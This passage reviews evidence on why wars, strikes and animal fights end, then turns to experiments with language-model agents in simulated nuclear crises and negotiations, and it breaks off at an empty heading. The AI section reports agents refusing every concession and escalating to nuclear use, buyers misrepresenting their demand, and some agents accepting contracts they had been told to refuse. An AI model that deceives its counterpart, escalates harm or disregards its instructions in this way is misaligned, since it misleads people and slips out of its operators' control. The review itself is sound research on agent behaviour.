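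## Tests on wars, strikes and animal contests

Applying these comparisons to a real fight requires knowing what the parties believed, what they offered each other and how the fighting affected them. Records rarely contain all three, so researchers have tested parts of the informational account separately. Political scientists count battles and casualties, economists compare strikes with the wages that follow them, and biologists stage fights between animals they have already measured.

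### Does more fighting bring a war closer to its end?

In *Settling It on the Field*, Ramsay (2008) examined 379 battles from twentieth-century wars, using a data set compiled for the US Army. He split wars with several participants into pairs of opponents, which gave him 35 pairs, and checked whether each battle was the last between its pair. About one in eleven battles was. He used the number of days the two sides had spent in battle as a measure of how much they could have learned.

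If battles gradually bring the two sides' beliefs together, each battle should be more likely than the one before to end the war. Ramsay contrasts this with a screening account, in which some states bluff their way into a war they do not want and get out quickly, while others would fight even under complete information. On the screening account, the chance that a battle ends the war should rise at first and fall once the bluffers have left.

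The second pattern fits his results better. The chance that a war would end rose over the first 30 or 40 days of battle and then fell for a long time. After 250 to 300 days, a war was less likely to end than it had been at the first battle. The chance rose steeply in the longest wars, and Ramsay attributes this rise to exhaustion. The curve kept its shape when he left out the Second World War or the Arab-Israeli wars.

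He also tested other features of the fighting:

| Feature | Relation to the chance that a battle ended the war |
|---|---|
| One side was losing troops at a higher rate | Higher, but not statistically significant in the main analysis |
| The losses departed sharply from the earlier trend | Up from about 8% to 25% in extreme cases, but not significant in the main analysis |
| The side that started the war had won more battles than it had lost | Lower by about one percentage point for each extra victory |
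| The two sides had equal military capabilities | Higher than when one side had a slight advantage |

The result for victories fits the earlier example of a party that raises its demands when it learns it is winning. The result is also relevant to the premise that the parties have nothing left to learn that would lead them to settle.

The long fall in the chance of a war ending is weaker evidence for screening than it looks, because the wars that are easier to end may end first, as in Powell's conjecture about long civil wars. Suppose half of all wars have a 20% chance of ending after each battle, the other half have a 2% chance, and these chances never change. The first battle ends 11% of the wars, but the eleventh ends only about 4% of those that remain. The early rise is more informative, because a mix of wars with fixed chances cannot produce it. Something must have changed within the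 wars, but it could have been either the damage or what the two sides learned. Ramsay controls for how unequal the losses were, but total losses also grow with every day of battle.

Ramsay's measure of an ending also includes military collapse, as long as no further battle followed. It includes the only recorded battle between Britain and Japan, in Malaya in 1941, although treating doubtful endings like this one differently did not change his results. The data omit naval battles, and most of the wars involve Western powers or Israel. With only 35 endings, the exact turning points of the curve are uncertain. When Ramsay allowed for fixed differences between wars and between decades, the relation with battle days kept its shape but was no longer statistically significant.

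A long period in which wars become less likely to end is also compatible with gradual, rational learning, because Fey showed that accurate but noisy evidence can raise the risk of fighting before it lowers it. Ramsay's results are evidence against the simple version, in which every battle brings agreement closer.

Weisiger (2016) notes in *Learning from the Battlefield* that theorists disagree about how, and how much, battlefield information promotes settlement. He argues that settlement becomes more likely after more extensive fighting, and that a country is more willing to make concessions when its battlefield results have got worse. He tested this with data on when each participant's battle deaths occurred in interstate wars, including many wars missing from Ramsay's sample. His findings support a role for information. But a country whose results are worsening is also losing soldiers,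 so the test doesn't separate the effect of new information from the effect of those losses.

Weisiger also considers domestic politics. A leader who took the country into a war may find it hard to accept bad news, while a successor who had no part in that decision can act on it. If a war ends soon after a change of leader, the evidence may have been available for months, and it would then be a mistake to assume that it came from the last battle.

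### What leaders believed and offered

Dan Reiter's *How Wars End* (2009) measures learning more directly, using what leaders said and wrote while deciding whether to continue fighting. These records can show that a government revised its estimate, and whether it gave that as the reason for its decision. Reiter found that leaders often kept or raised their demands after defeats, which is direct evidence on whether parties stop because of what they have learned.

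The Korean War, one of his cases, shows how hard it can be to separate information from commitment, even with good records. The landing at Inchon in September 1950 routed the North Korean army. American forces then crossed into the North, and the aim changed from restoring the old border to uniting the country. The victory made a larger gain look possible. It also offered a chance to remove the army that might attack again, which would have appealed to a government that no longer trusted the North to respect a border.

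Reiter's approach covers only a few wars, chosen partly because their records are good, and leaders may write down reasons that will look respectable later. A historian who knows how a war ended may also give too much weight to documents that seem to explain the outcome.

Offers leave a more public record, but talks are not always attempts to settle. *Quantifying Two Centuries of War*, a chapter of Eric Min's book *Words of War* (2025), describes data on fighting and negotiation in more than ninety interstate wars between 1823 and 2003. Min treats wartime diplomacy as strategic, and argues in a later chapter, *Talking to Fight*, that outside pressure and battlefield trends together explain much about negotiation.

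In an earlier article, *Talking While Fighting* (2020), Min found that states have negotiated during wars more often since 1945, but that these talks are a much poorer guide than earlier ones to whether the war is about to end. He attributes the change to international pressure for peace. A government under such pressure may talk to satisfy its allies or to gain time to regroup. Its opponent then learns little when the government refuses an offer, and an observer who counted every round of talks as a serious offer would overestimate how much screening took place.

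### Paraguay's defeats

In *Logics of War*, Weisiger (2013) uses statistics on wars between states and nine case studies to examine why a few wars become so long and destructive. He finds that when leaders go to war expecting an easy victory, events usually correct them quickly and with fairly few casualties, which makes a negotiated agreement easier to reach. He attributes the most destructive wars mainly to mistrust of the opponent's intentions. One of his cases is the war of 1864 to 1870 between Paraguay and an alliance of Brazil, Argentina and Uruguay.

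Paraguay's ruler, Francisco Solano López, attacked Brazil in 1864 and Argentina the following year. By September 1865 his navy had suffered a crippling defeat, and an army he had sent abroad had surrendered. A year later he met the Argentine president, Bartolomé Mitre, to discuss peace, but they reached no agreement. Ten days later the allies lost thousands of men in a failed assault at Curupayty, but they did not settle either. They occupied the Paraguayan capital in January 1869. López fought on in the interior until Brazilian soldiers killed him in March 1870.

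If the allies believed that López would attack again whenever he could, no settlement that left him in power would have been safe. The treaty they signed in May 1865 supports this reading, because it bound them to keep fighting until they had overthrown his government. Learning more about Paraguay's army would not have changed that demand. Their refusal to settle after Curupayty also fits, since a defeat gave them no reason to trust López more.

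López also had a personal reason to continue, because peace on the allies' terms would have removed him from power. A settlement that left Paraguay better off could still have been worse for him. His position resembles that of the governing faction in the earlier example, which stood to lose power after a compromise. His willingness to meet Mitre is some evidence that, at least in 1866, he did not simply want to fight.

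Private information could also explain part of the war. After Curupayty, and with revolts breaking out in the Argentine provinces, López had some reason to hope that the alliance would fall apart. That hope is a much weaker explanation for why he kept fighting after the allies took his capital. By then he may have been unable to accept the evidence, or may have preferred death to exile. The length of the war is not enough to tell which of these explanations is right. The treaty is better evidence because it records what the allies demanded before most of the fighting, and so before they could learn from it.

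### Why a longer strike should bring a lower wage

Economists usually know the terms on which a strike ended, and wages are easier to compare across cases than peace treaties. The simplest screening model predicts that longer strikes end in lower wages. In this model, the firm knows how profitable it will be and the union does not. The union starts with a high wage demand and lowers it as the strike goes on. A very profitable firm pays the high wage at once because every day of the strike costs it a lot. A less profitable firm loses less by waiting, so it waits for a lower wage.

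Tracy (1988) gives a numerical example in *Testing Strategic Bargaining Models Using Stock Market Data*. The firm's earnings before wages could be anywhere between 50 and 100, and the workers could get 48 elsewhere. The union can make up to ten demands, and each round of delay reduces the value of an agreement to either side by 10%. The table is calculated from his formulas.

| Round | Union's demand | Earnings of the firms that accept |
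|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64.0 | Above 89.3 |
| 2 | 61.2 | 81.0 to 89.3 |
| 3 | 59.0 | 74.6 to 81.0 |
| 5 | 55.9 | 65.6 to 69.6 |
| 7 | 53.9 | 60.1 to 62.5 |
| 9 | 52.7 | 56.6 to 58.1 |

A firm with earnings of 100 keeps 36 if it accepts the first demand. If it waits for the second, it keeps 38.8, but the delay makes that worth only 34.9, so it accepts at once. A firm with earnings of 80 keeps 16 if it accepts the first demand, while waiting is worth 16.9 after the delay, so it lets the strike happen. Across many negotiations, longer strikes should go with lower wages.

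McConnell (1989), in *Strikes, Wages, and Private Information*, found this relation in a large sample of American labour contracts. The real wage was about 3% lower after a strike of 100 days. McConnell's 1987 working paper used about 3,000 contracts from 1970 to 1981 and measured what the parties were bargaining over, the average real wage they could expect over the life of the contract. It also controlled for lasting differences between pairs of firms and unions, which could otherwise have hidden the decline if, for example, well-paid workers tended to strike more often.

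A 3% decline is small, but it may make waiting worthwhile for some firms. Over a three-year contract, it would save a firm about 33 days' wages, in exchange for 100 days of whatever the firm earns after paying its workers. Leaving aside its other losses, the firm gains if those earnings are less than about a third of its wage bill. The slope is therefore compatible with screening, though most of the variation in wages has other causes. In the working paper, the most important were lasting differences between bargaining pairs and a general time trend.

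The result also varies between studies. According to Tracy, McConnell estimated the steepest fall in wages outside manufacturing, at 7% over 100 days, while the economist Cynthia Gramm found that wages rose with strike length. David Card's *Strikes and Wages* (1990) tested the prediction on Canadian contracts. Tracy reports that an earlier version compared the change in wages from one contract to the next and found no systematic relation with strikes.

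Card's result counts against the simple model in which only the firm has private information, but it does not rule out private information as a cause of strikes. If the firm is unsure how little the workers would accept, it raises its offers as the strike goes on, and longer strikes should bring higher wages. Tracy notes that if both sides have private information, the model may make no clear prediction. A sample that mixes strikes where only the firm has private information with strikes where only the workers do could show no relation between strike length and wages, even if every strike revealed private information.

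The slope can also flatten because the strike itself changes the parties' positions. Strikers find temporary work, the firm hires replacements, and inventories and strike funds run out. *Wage Bargaining with Time Varying Threats* (Cramton and Tracy, 1994) shows that if a dispute will become more expensive later, it lasts longer, and wages fall more slowly in the short run and may even rise. The final wage depends mostly on what the parties could do in a long strike. *Bargaining and Strikes* (Hart, 1989) uses a decline in the firm's profitability after a certain point in the strike to explain how private information can sustain a long strike when offers come close together. In such cases, the settlement date may depend as much on when inventories ran out as on when the union learned enough to settle.

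Wage studies give some evidence that the hidden fact was what the parties needed to know, because a falling wage suggests that the settlement terms responded to that fact. They give much less evidence that the union's beliefs changed, since they infer that change from the wage.

### Looking for learning in share prices

Tracy tried to measure the learning separately, using share prices. A union does not publish its estimate of a firm's future profits, but investors trade on theirs, and the share price should vary more when they are uncertain. Tracy assumed that investors and the union are unsure of the same things and learn together during negotiations, so the price should become steadier after a settlement.

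He started with 7,712 negotiations over large American contracts from 1970 to 1981. He removed those with incomplete dates or missing share prices, and those that overlapped with another negotiation at the same firm, which left 530, including 62 strikes. He compared the variance of each firm's daily returns in two three-month periods, one starting six months before the old contract expired and the other a week after the settlement. He adjusted for changes in the variance of the whole market.

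With this adjustment, the variance was significantly lower after strikes than before them. It was also significantly lower after negotiations settled without a strike or a delay, with or without the adjustment. Tracy applied the same test to pairs of dates in the middle of a contract, when there was no bargaining, and found no significant fall.

But the effect was modest. Before the market adjustment, the variance fell by about 12% in the median strike, compared with about 5% in the middle of a contract, and it rose in more than 40% of strikes. The comparison also can't separate what the parties learned about the firm from the effect of the contract itself. Investors learn from a new contract what the firm will have to pay its workers for the next few years, so signing it would make the firm's profits easier to predict even if its managers had never hidden anything.

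Tracy tested two more predictions. While a strike continues, investors should infer that the firm is less profitable than they had thought, so its shares should fall. The shares should rise when the strike ends, because settling shows that the firm is more profitable than those that would have held out. The shares fell by an average of 1.4% over a strike, relative to the return predicted from the market's movements, and rose by about 0.2% on the day of the settlement. But lost production could also explain the fall, and investors' relief that the losses were over could explain the rise. The shares of firms that settled without a strike fell by 0.2% to 0.3%, although the model predicted that they would rise.

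Tracy also examined 106 delays, in which the old contract expired and the parties went on negotiating without a strike. He found no significant fall in variance after a delay, and no loss of share value during one. This fits the view that bargaining reveals little unless delay is expensive. It also counts somewhat against the explanation based on signing, since a delay ends in a signed contract too. But with only 106 cases, the test could have missed a small effect.

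### Holding out until the other side gives in

The unions in these models lower their demands step by step, but in some strikes each side may wait for the other to give in. *Strategic Bargaining Models and Interpretation of Strike Data* (Kennan and Wilson, 1989) compares this war of attrition with screening and with signalling, in which the informed side uses delay to prove its claim, as when a firm endures a strike to show that it cannot afford a high wage. The paper checks all three against the general features of Canadian and American strikes, comparing their predictions about how often strikes occur, how long they last, how quickly they settle and on what terms.

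*Wage Strikes in 1880s America* tests the war of attrition by relating the outcome and length of strikes to the value of the disputed wage change and to each side's cost of continuing. The study does not reject the model, but this does not confirm it, because another model could fit the same strikes.

Evidence from early Canadian strikes suggests that the best model depends on the issue. *What Did Unions Do... An Analysis of Canadian Strike Data, 1901-14* compares screening with a war of attrition and with a model in which strikes come in waves. Screening performs poorly for strikes over issues other than wages. This makes sense if the hidden fact is the firm's profits, which determine what it can pay but may have little to do with whether it will recognise a union or change a work rule. A combination of strike waves and attrition best explains how long strikes over several issues lasted.

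These comparisons help explain bargaining, but they do less to identify the cause of a strike. The version of the war of attrition in the 1880s study relies on private information, as screening does. Evidence that attrition fits better than screening therefore shows how the parties reveal what they know, but it does not test whether distrust or hostility caused the strike. Testing those explanations would require strikes in which both sides already knew the firm's finances, or in which an arbitrator could enforce the terms.

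A union can also put pressure on a firm through a holdout, in which employees keep working at the old wage after their contract expires. *Strikes and Holdouts in Wage Bargaining* (Cramton and Tracy 1992) finds that a strike is more likely after the real wage has dropped or unemployment has declined. Striking is then more attractive to workers because the old wage buys less or other jobs are easier to find. The firm's private information can be the same in a holdout and in a strike, so a strike may be better evidence about the labour market than about how much the union had to learn.

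### How an animal could judge its rival

Animals fight over food, territory and mates, and most of these fights end when one animal leaves. Animals cannot agree to divide the prize or make promises about the future, so biologists do not have to interpret offers or guarantees. They can focus on an animal's decision to continue or quit, and ask whether it depends on what the animal has learned about its rival.

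In *Evolution of Fighting Behaviour* (1983), the biologists Magnus Enquist and Olof Leimar proposed that animals learn their relative fighting ability by fighting. In their sequential assessment model, every exchange, such as a push or a bite, gives each animal a noisy sample of how its ability compares with its opponent's. The animal averages these samples as the fight goes on. It quits when the average and the number of samples make it sufficiently sure that it is the weaker one.

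The process resembles estimating whether a coin is biased. Suppose each sample equals the true difference in ability, d, plus a random error with a standard deviation of 1. After n exchanges, the error in the average has a standard deviation of 1/√n. If the weaker animal quits when the average is two of these standard deviations below zero, it will typically need about

n = (2/d)²

exchanges. If d is 1, that is four exchanges. If d is 0.5, it is 16, and if d is 0.25, it is 64. Enquist and Leimar do not fix the level of confidence in this way. They derive the quitting threshold from the value of the prize and the costs of fighting, so an animal with more to gain demands stronger evidence before it leaves.

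The model predicts that closely matched animals will fight for longest, because each needs many samples to find out which is weaker. In wars, however, Ramsay found that a battle was more likely to be the last when the two sides had equal capabilities than when one had a slight advantage. He suggests that equally matched states have little hope of long-term success, which gives both a reason to settle. Evenly matched animals cannot propose a settlement, so each can only fight on or give up the prize.

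Enquist, Leimar and colleagues tested the model in 1990 on a small cichlid fish, *Nannacara anomala*. Fights lasted longer when the fish were closer in weight, as the model predicts. For many years, biologists took this kind of pattern as evidence that animals were assessing their opponents.

### A correlation that requires no assessment

Phillip Taylor and Robert Elwood showed in *The Mismeasure of Animal Contests* (2003) that the same relation can appear when no animal learns anything about its opponent. In a self-assessment model, each animal quits when it reaches its own limit, set for example by its energy reserves, so the loser's limit determines how long the fight lasts. Larger animals usually have higher limits, so the smaller animal usually loses.

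Suppose animals are between 10 and 20 millimetres long, with every length equally likely, and each gives up after one minute for each millimetre of its own length, whatever the size of its opponent. If two animals are the same length, that length could be anything from 10 to 20 millimetres, so their fights last 15 minutes on average. If they differ by 8 millimetres, the smaller must be between 10 and 12 millimetres long, because the larger can't exceed 20, so their fights last 11 minutes on average.

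Fights between animals that differ in size by d millimetres last 15 − d/2 minutes on average. The correlation between size difference and fight length is −0.5, which most biologists would consider strong, but it arises only because the loser is usually small when the difference is large.

Taylor and Elwood recommended examining the loser's size and the winner's size separately. If animals quit at their own limits (self-assessment), fights should last longer when the loser is larger, and the winner's size should make no difference once the loser's is accounted for. If they compare themselves with their opponents (mutual assessment), fights should also be shorter when the winner is larger, and the two effects should be about equally strong. When opponents are the same size, two large animals should fight for longer than two small ones under self-assessment, but their absolute size should not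 matter under mutual assessment.

A third model makes the results harder to interpret. In 1998 the biologist Robert Payne proposed cumulative assessment, in which an animal still quits at its own limit, but injuries from the opponent bring it closer to that limit. A stronger opponent does more damage and so shortens the fight, even though the loser never estimates its opponent's strength.

For example, suppose a loser of size x can bear damage proportional to x, and a winner of size y inflicts damage at a rate proportional to y. The fight then lasts for a time proportional to x/y, which is longer for larger losers and shorter for larger winners, just as under mutual assessment. With these proportions, the test on pairs of equal size fails too, because x/y is 1 whatever their size. That test works only if the damage an animal can bear grows faster or slower with size than the rate at which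 it inflicts damage.

| How an animal decides to quit | Larger loser | Larger winner | Larger animals in an equal pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compares itself with its opponent | Longer fight | Shorter fight | No change |
| Reaches its own limit | Longer fight | No separate effect | Longer fight |
| Reaches its own limit, which damage brings closer | Longer fight | Shorter fight | Depends on how damage grows with size |

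The same difficulty arises in war when a lost battle both informs and weakens the loser. Taylor and Elwood's result is relevant to the premise that a party stopped because of what it had learned. In their example, a researcher could observe hundreds of fights, measure every animal exactly and still find a strong pattern that looked like learning where there was none.

### What later experiments found

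Biologists have since found different rules in different species. Prenter, Elwood and Taylor (2006) studied male amphipods, small crustaceans that fight over females, and concluded that the males assess only themselves. Hsu and colleagues (2008) found that killifish seem to change rules during a fight. The fish compared themselves with their opponents when deciding whether to escalate from display to physical attack, but once they escalated, the loser's own limit determined how long the fight lasted.

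The killifish result means that whether the loser seems to have learned anything can depend on which part of the fight is observed. An observer who saw only the final phase would conclude that the loser had learned nothing, even though learning had determined whether that phase took place. This resembles Fearon's point about a party that attacks because it thinks the other is bluffing, since what explains the start of a fight may not explain its end.

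Briffa and Elwood (2009) warned that separate measurements of winners and losers still leave the rules hard to distinguish, largely because of cumulative assessment. Rillich and colleagues (2007) changed the information directly by covering the eyes of some crickets and disabling the mandibles of others, then matching them against each other. This altered what a cricket could perceive, or what its opponent could do to it, without relying on natural differences in size. They concluded that a cricket persists until the accumulated effect of its opponent's actions becomes too great.

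Biologists also disagree about what counts as assessment. Elwood and Gareth Arnott (2012) argued that biologists should not credit animals with comparing two fighting abilities when a simpler rule explains their behaviour. Tim Fawcett and Sophie Mowles replied the following year that a comparison need not require complex thought, because a simple response to the opponent's signals could have the same effect. They seem right that the complexity of the rule is a separate matter. To identify why an animal quit, biologists need to know whether it would have decided differently if it had received different information about its opponent but suffered the same damage.

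*Further Mismeasures of Animal Contests* (2019), by Kenneth Chapin, Paulo Peixoto and Briffa, treats the use of information about oneself and about the opponent as matters of degree rather than separate categories. An animal may rely mostly on its own condition and slightly on its rival's. A test that forces each species into one category can therefore give a clear but misleading result. Tests on wars could have the same problem, since a government may be both discouraged by a defeat and short of soldiers.

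### What researchers can observe

| | Wars | Strikes | Animal contests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Leaders' papers, for a few well-documented cases | Share prices as a substitute for the union's beliefs | No direct record, but experimenters can control what an animal perceives |
| Costs | Casualties, with gaps and disputed figures | Length of the strike, lost pay and lost output | Time, injury and energy use |
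| Strength | Troops and industrial capacity, which predict performance poorly | Company accounts and strike funds | Size and weight, which experimenters can choose |
| Terms | Treaties and some offers | Final wages, but fewer records of earlier demands | None, because one animal leaves |

War is the only one of these fields in which the parties regularly leave written reasons for continuing, but researchers cannot rerun a war with one side made stronger. Strikes provide many similar cases with comparable terms, but the data usually lack the most important belief, the union's estimate of what the firm can pay, and Tracy's substitute for it is itself affected by the contract.

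Biologists have the best measures of strength and of what each side loses by fighting. Briffa and Elwood, for example, measured lactate and glucose in hermit crabs after fights over shells, as direct indicators of fatigue. A comparable measure for a government would have to combine its reserves of soldiers, money and public support. But an animal's fighting ability depends on more than its size, and animals cannot report what they have concluded about their opponents.

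Experiments on animals can also separate the effects of what a fight reveals from the effects of the damage it does, which studies of wars and strikes can rarely do. Rui Oliveira and colleagues (1998) let male Siamese fighting fish watch two others fight, then introduced each watcher to one of the fighters. Watchers took longer to approach a fish they had seen win than one they had seen lose. There was no such difference when they had not seen the fight. The watchers had suffered no damage from the fight, so what they saw must have changed their behaviour. The experiment did not test whether knowing more about an opponent would make a fish give up a fight already under way.

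## What the end of a fight between AI agents shows

The fighting fish learned about an opponent before they met it, but with AI agents a researcher can reveal an opponent's strength in the middle of a fight, keep everything else the same, and see which agents stop. Most of these agents are large language models, programs trained on text that can read the rules of a game and reply with a move. Researchers have recently set them against each other in simulated wars and negotiations, but have rarely designed these experiments to show why a fight ends.

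### Strength, resolve and type

A researcher can set an AI agent's strength by deciding how many missiles or how much money each side has, and can check it by playing the game to the end many times. Resolve is harder to control. A researcher can tell an agent that it loses 3 points in every round of fighting, but the agent's training also affects how hard it tries to avoid losing them.

An agent has an assigned type and a trained disposition. The assigned type is what the researcher tells one agent and hides from the other, such as the highest price that agent can pay. In the price negotiations of *TERMS-Bench* (2026), for example, an agent has to infer its opponent's type from the opponent's prices and wording. The trained disposition is how the model tends to act whatever its assigned type. An opponent may need to learn about both, but a disposition is not quite private information, because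 a model may predict its own behavior no better than its opponent can.

A fight is costly in the sense used so far if some settlement would leave both agents better off by their own standards. Whether one exists depends on what the agents are trying to achieve. If they care only about finishing ahead of each other, there is no such settlement, however many points they lose by fighting. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* distinguishes conflict that is costly for people from conflict that is costly for the AI systems themselves. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of what people can.) A war could destroy resources that people need and still suit both systems better than any settlement.

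### What becomes easier to test

A researcher can rerun a game between AI agents with both sides fully informed to see whether they still fight, which historians cannot do with a war. The researcher can also save a game at round five and restart it fifty times with one sentence changed. An agent can be given new information without any damage to its forces, whereas fighting in a war informs and damages at the same time. In every round, the researcher can ask each agent how strong it thinks its opponent is.

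A hundred games between copies of one model, all given the same instructions, are more like one pair of opponents meeting repeatedly than a hundred different wars. They can show precisely how that model plays that game, but little about how other models would.

Games also end for reasons unrelated to the opponent. An agent may reach a turn limit, use up its text budget, follow an instruction never to give in, or play a stubborn character because the researcher asked it to. Biologists found that an animal that quits can seem to have judged its rival when it has only reached its own limit. An agent that stops when its budget runs out could mislead an observer in the same way.

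### Nuclear crises without a settlement

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran 21 simulated nuclear crises between OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself. Every turn, both sides simultaneously announced an intention and chose one of 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war. The side that chose the more aggressive action usually gained territory, and a large enough lead ended the game in a knockout.

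Each agent knew the state of its own forces and had an intelligence estimate of the other's. It also had a description of both leaders and a record of what the other side had recently announced and done. The clearest private information was about accidents. Once an agent used nuclear signals or weapons, a random error could make its action more aggressive than the one it had chosen, and only that agent learned it was an accident.

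Either 18 or 19 of the games ended in a knockout (Payne's text and table differ), and territory decided the rest when time ran out. No agent surrendered or chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. The mildest action any agent took was a return to pre-crisis positions, which made up about 7% of choices.

This doesn't necessarily show a preference for fighting, because the rules included no settlement that the agents could refuse. A game could end only by knockout, surrender, all-out nuclear war by both sides, or the turn limit. An agent that conceded tended to lose territory, and the other side didn't have to give anything in return. Payne also told the agents in one scenario that appearing weak would make their allies defect, and in another that defeat would mean prison or execution for their leaders.

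Payne suggests that training may make capitulation hard for a model to learn, or that the models treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation. Several of the scenarios included wording more or less to that effect. Payne also argues that the Cold War setting did not dictate the results, because each model kept its own style whichever side it played. That is good evidence that the models differ, but all three refused to concede, so the refusal could have come from the instructions and rules they shared.

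### Endings that came from the scenario

Twelve of Payne's games had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, and the other nine had only a general limit of 40 turns. Against other models, GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games without a deadline but won six of the eight with one. With a deadline, the median of its highest action in each game rose from 175 to 900 on Payne's scale, where all-out nuclear war is 1,000. Half of the deadline games ended within two turns of the deadline.

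Payne notes that the deadlines came with different stories, including one in which the enemy was about to launch a first strike, so the results cannot separate the effect of the time limit from that of the story. Either would be a cause of escalation that the researcher introduced.

GPT-5.2's opponents often learned that it was restrained, which was true until the deadline approached. On the last turn of one game, Gemini cited GPT-5.2's record of doing less than it threatened and predicted a conventional attack, but GPT-5.2 launched a nuclear one. The rule for learning from battles assumes that the opponent's type stays the same, so an agent that followed it perfectly could have made the same mistake.

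GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice, both times because the accident rule escalated a lesser action it had chosen. A record of only the resulting actions would make it look as if the model had chosen all-out war. Some of Payne's footnotes describe it that way, although the main text explains the accidents.

*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) tested the effect of an announced time limit more directly, in a simpler game. The 320 games used GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini. In each period every agent either attacked or did nothing, and the first attack ended the game. The agents knew how each outcome ranked for both sides, so there was no hidden type to learn. The game was in effect a commitment problem, because each agent would gain by attacking an opponent that held back and nothing enforced a promise of restraint.

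| Version of the game | Games that ended in war |
|---|---|
| Two agents, length unknown to them | 65% |
| Two agents told that there would be ten periods | 100% |
| Two agents that could send messages | 42.5% |
| Three agents | 81.3% |

Every version had a maximum of ten periods. Telling the agents about this limit raised the chance of war from 65% to 100%. Messages made war less likely even though the agents didn't have to keep their promises, which suggests that some attacks came from doubt about what the other agent was about to do.

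In the basic version, wars between two agents nearly always began in the first period, before either could learn anything from the other's conduct. The first attack also ended the game, so these results are evidence about why agents start fights, but not about what would have made them stop.

### Bargaining with a hidden type

Negotiation experiments allow settlements, and many include private information. Failing to agree usually causes delay rather than destruction, so these experiments are closer to strikes than to wars. Ending without a deal can also be the right result. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026), the buyer and seller each have a hidden reservation price, so neither knows whether any price would suit both. In the war models, by contrast, fighting causes losses, so fully informed parties always have something to gain by settling.

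In other games, neither agent has a hidden type for the other to discover. *Grounding Natural Language for Multi-agent Decision-Making with Multi-agentic LLMs* (2025) includes a war of attrition in which the prize is worth the same to both agents and both know its value. An agent cannot quit this game because it has learned how much the other wants the prize.

The most detailed evidence comes from *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026), which reports 9,840 negotiations with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. In the 2,160 main games, each model bargained with a copy of itself over a supply contract. The buyer knew whether demand would average 80 units or 40, while the seller thought each equally likely. They had ten rounds to agree on a quantity and a payment, and both knew how much of a deal's value each side would lose with every round of delay.

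The models agreed in 98.9% of these games, after 2.98 rounds on average. Rational bargainers would have needed only 1.25 rounds in the equilibrium that Liang and Xu used as a benchmark. A comparison within the experiment counts against the explanation that the sellers were slow to learn the buyer's type. The benchmark is one round when the buyer makes the first offer, because the buyer can reveal its type at once, and 1.5 rounds when the seller does, because the seller has to test the buyer. The models took nearly the same number of rounds in both cases, 2.97 when the buyer went first and 2.99 when the seller did.

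In their first offers, buyers with high demand asked for 78 units on average and those with low demand asked for 42, so the sellers could usually have worked out the buyer's type in the first round. Yet the talks typically went on for two more rounds. The sellers may not have drawn the inference, or may not have trusted it. Liang and Xu classified about 14% of the average high-demand buyer's turns as attempts to pass for a low-demand buyer. But the agents could also have been haggling over how to divide the profit, which they would have had to do even if the seller had known the buyer's type from the start.

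A quick agreement is not good evidence of learning either. The three weakest models settled soonest, after 2.75 rounds on average, but in 19% of their games one side accepted a contract on which it could expect to lose money, although Liang and Xu had told the agents to refuse such contracts. This happened in none of the three strongest models' games. An agent can therefore settle because it has miscalculated, and an observer who looked only at when it settled could wrongly conclude that it had learned enough.

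### What agents believe and what they do

Asking agents about their beliefs should help separate these explanations. Payne had each agent assess its opponent and predict the opponent's next action before choosing its own. On the scale that goes up to 1,000, the predictions were wrong by an average of 85 points for Claude, 97 for GPT-5.2 and 149 for Gemini. The agents were predicting their opponent's next move rather than its type. Because they had no option to settle, their predictions also could not show what an agent needs to believe before it settles.

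Payne also considers whether the agents' stated reasoning caused their choices. The agents wrote their assessments before choosing, so they could not have invented them afterwards as justification, but this order doesn't show that the assessments caused the choices. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 repeatedly described its position as getting worse but still held back. A stronger test would replace an agent's written forecast with a different one and check whether its action changed.

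In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) ran tests of this kind on three models whose internal workings can be inspected (Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and gpt-oss). The models played simple repeated games, a form of poker and a word game in which one player hides its identity. The researchers asked the models what they believed, and also trained a simple statistical tool called a probe to predict the hidden fact from the numbers inside the network. In four of five comparisons, the probe's estimates were more accurate than the models' own answers.

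They also used Bayes' rule, as Powell's model does for battles, to measure whether the AI models changed their beliefs by the right amount. In the repeated games, changes in the internal beliefs were about the right size at first and then became too small. The correlation between the actual and correct changes fell to less than half its starting value by round ten.

Underreaction of this kind could prolong a fight. In the earlier example, each round that B survived multiplied the odds that it was strong by 1.19, so ten rounds raised the probability from 25% to 65%. If A multiplied the odds by only 1.09 each round, ten rounds would raise the probability to just 44%, which a correct reasoner would reach after five. A would seem to be fighting on despite the evidence, although its estimate was moving in the right direction.

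A correct belief may not affect the choice either. In about 95% of the repeated games, the best response to the belief that the probe found would have earned more than the model's own play. When Sobotka and colleagues altered a model's internal numbers to change how it represented its opponent, its choices in the repeated games moved in the expected direction in about 70% of trials, compared with 50% by chance. So an agent may contain accurate information about its opponent and still keep fighting because it makes little use of that information.

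These results have limits. The models are smaller than the leading commercial ones, and in the repeated games they had to answer with a single letter, so they could not reason in writing. A probe also shows only that the information is present in the network. Beliefs that Sobotka and colleagues wrote into the instructions influenced the models more than internal beliefs did, though they did not consistently improve the results. Asking agents to state their beliefs could therefore change how they play, so researchers should also run some games without asking.

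*Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) tracks beliefs through a model's written reasoning and finds that they are related to its actions in most of the games. One opponent played tit-for-tat, cooperating at first and then copying the model's previous move. When the model recognised this strategy, it learned to cooperate. But it misjudged its opponent in almost half of the rounds. As rounds of mutual defection accumulated, it increasingly mistook tit-for-tat for an opponent that always defects.

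The model could have ended this conflict by cooperating, since its opponent would have copied it. But its own defections kept making the opponent look hostile. To an observer, the model would seem to have studied its opponent for many rounds and chosen to keep fighting.

This comes closest to relating an agent's beliefs to the end of a conflict, but the agents in these games do not bargain over terms or bear the losses of fighting until one side is defeated. No study found so far measures what an AI agent believes about its opponent's type in each round of a costly fight and relates those beliefs to when the agent settles.

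### Proving a type without fighting

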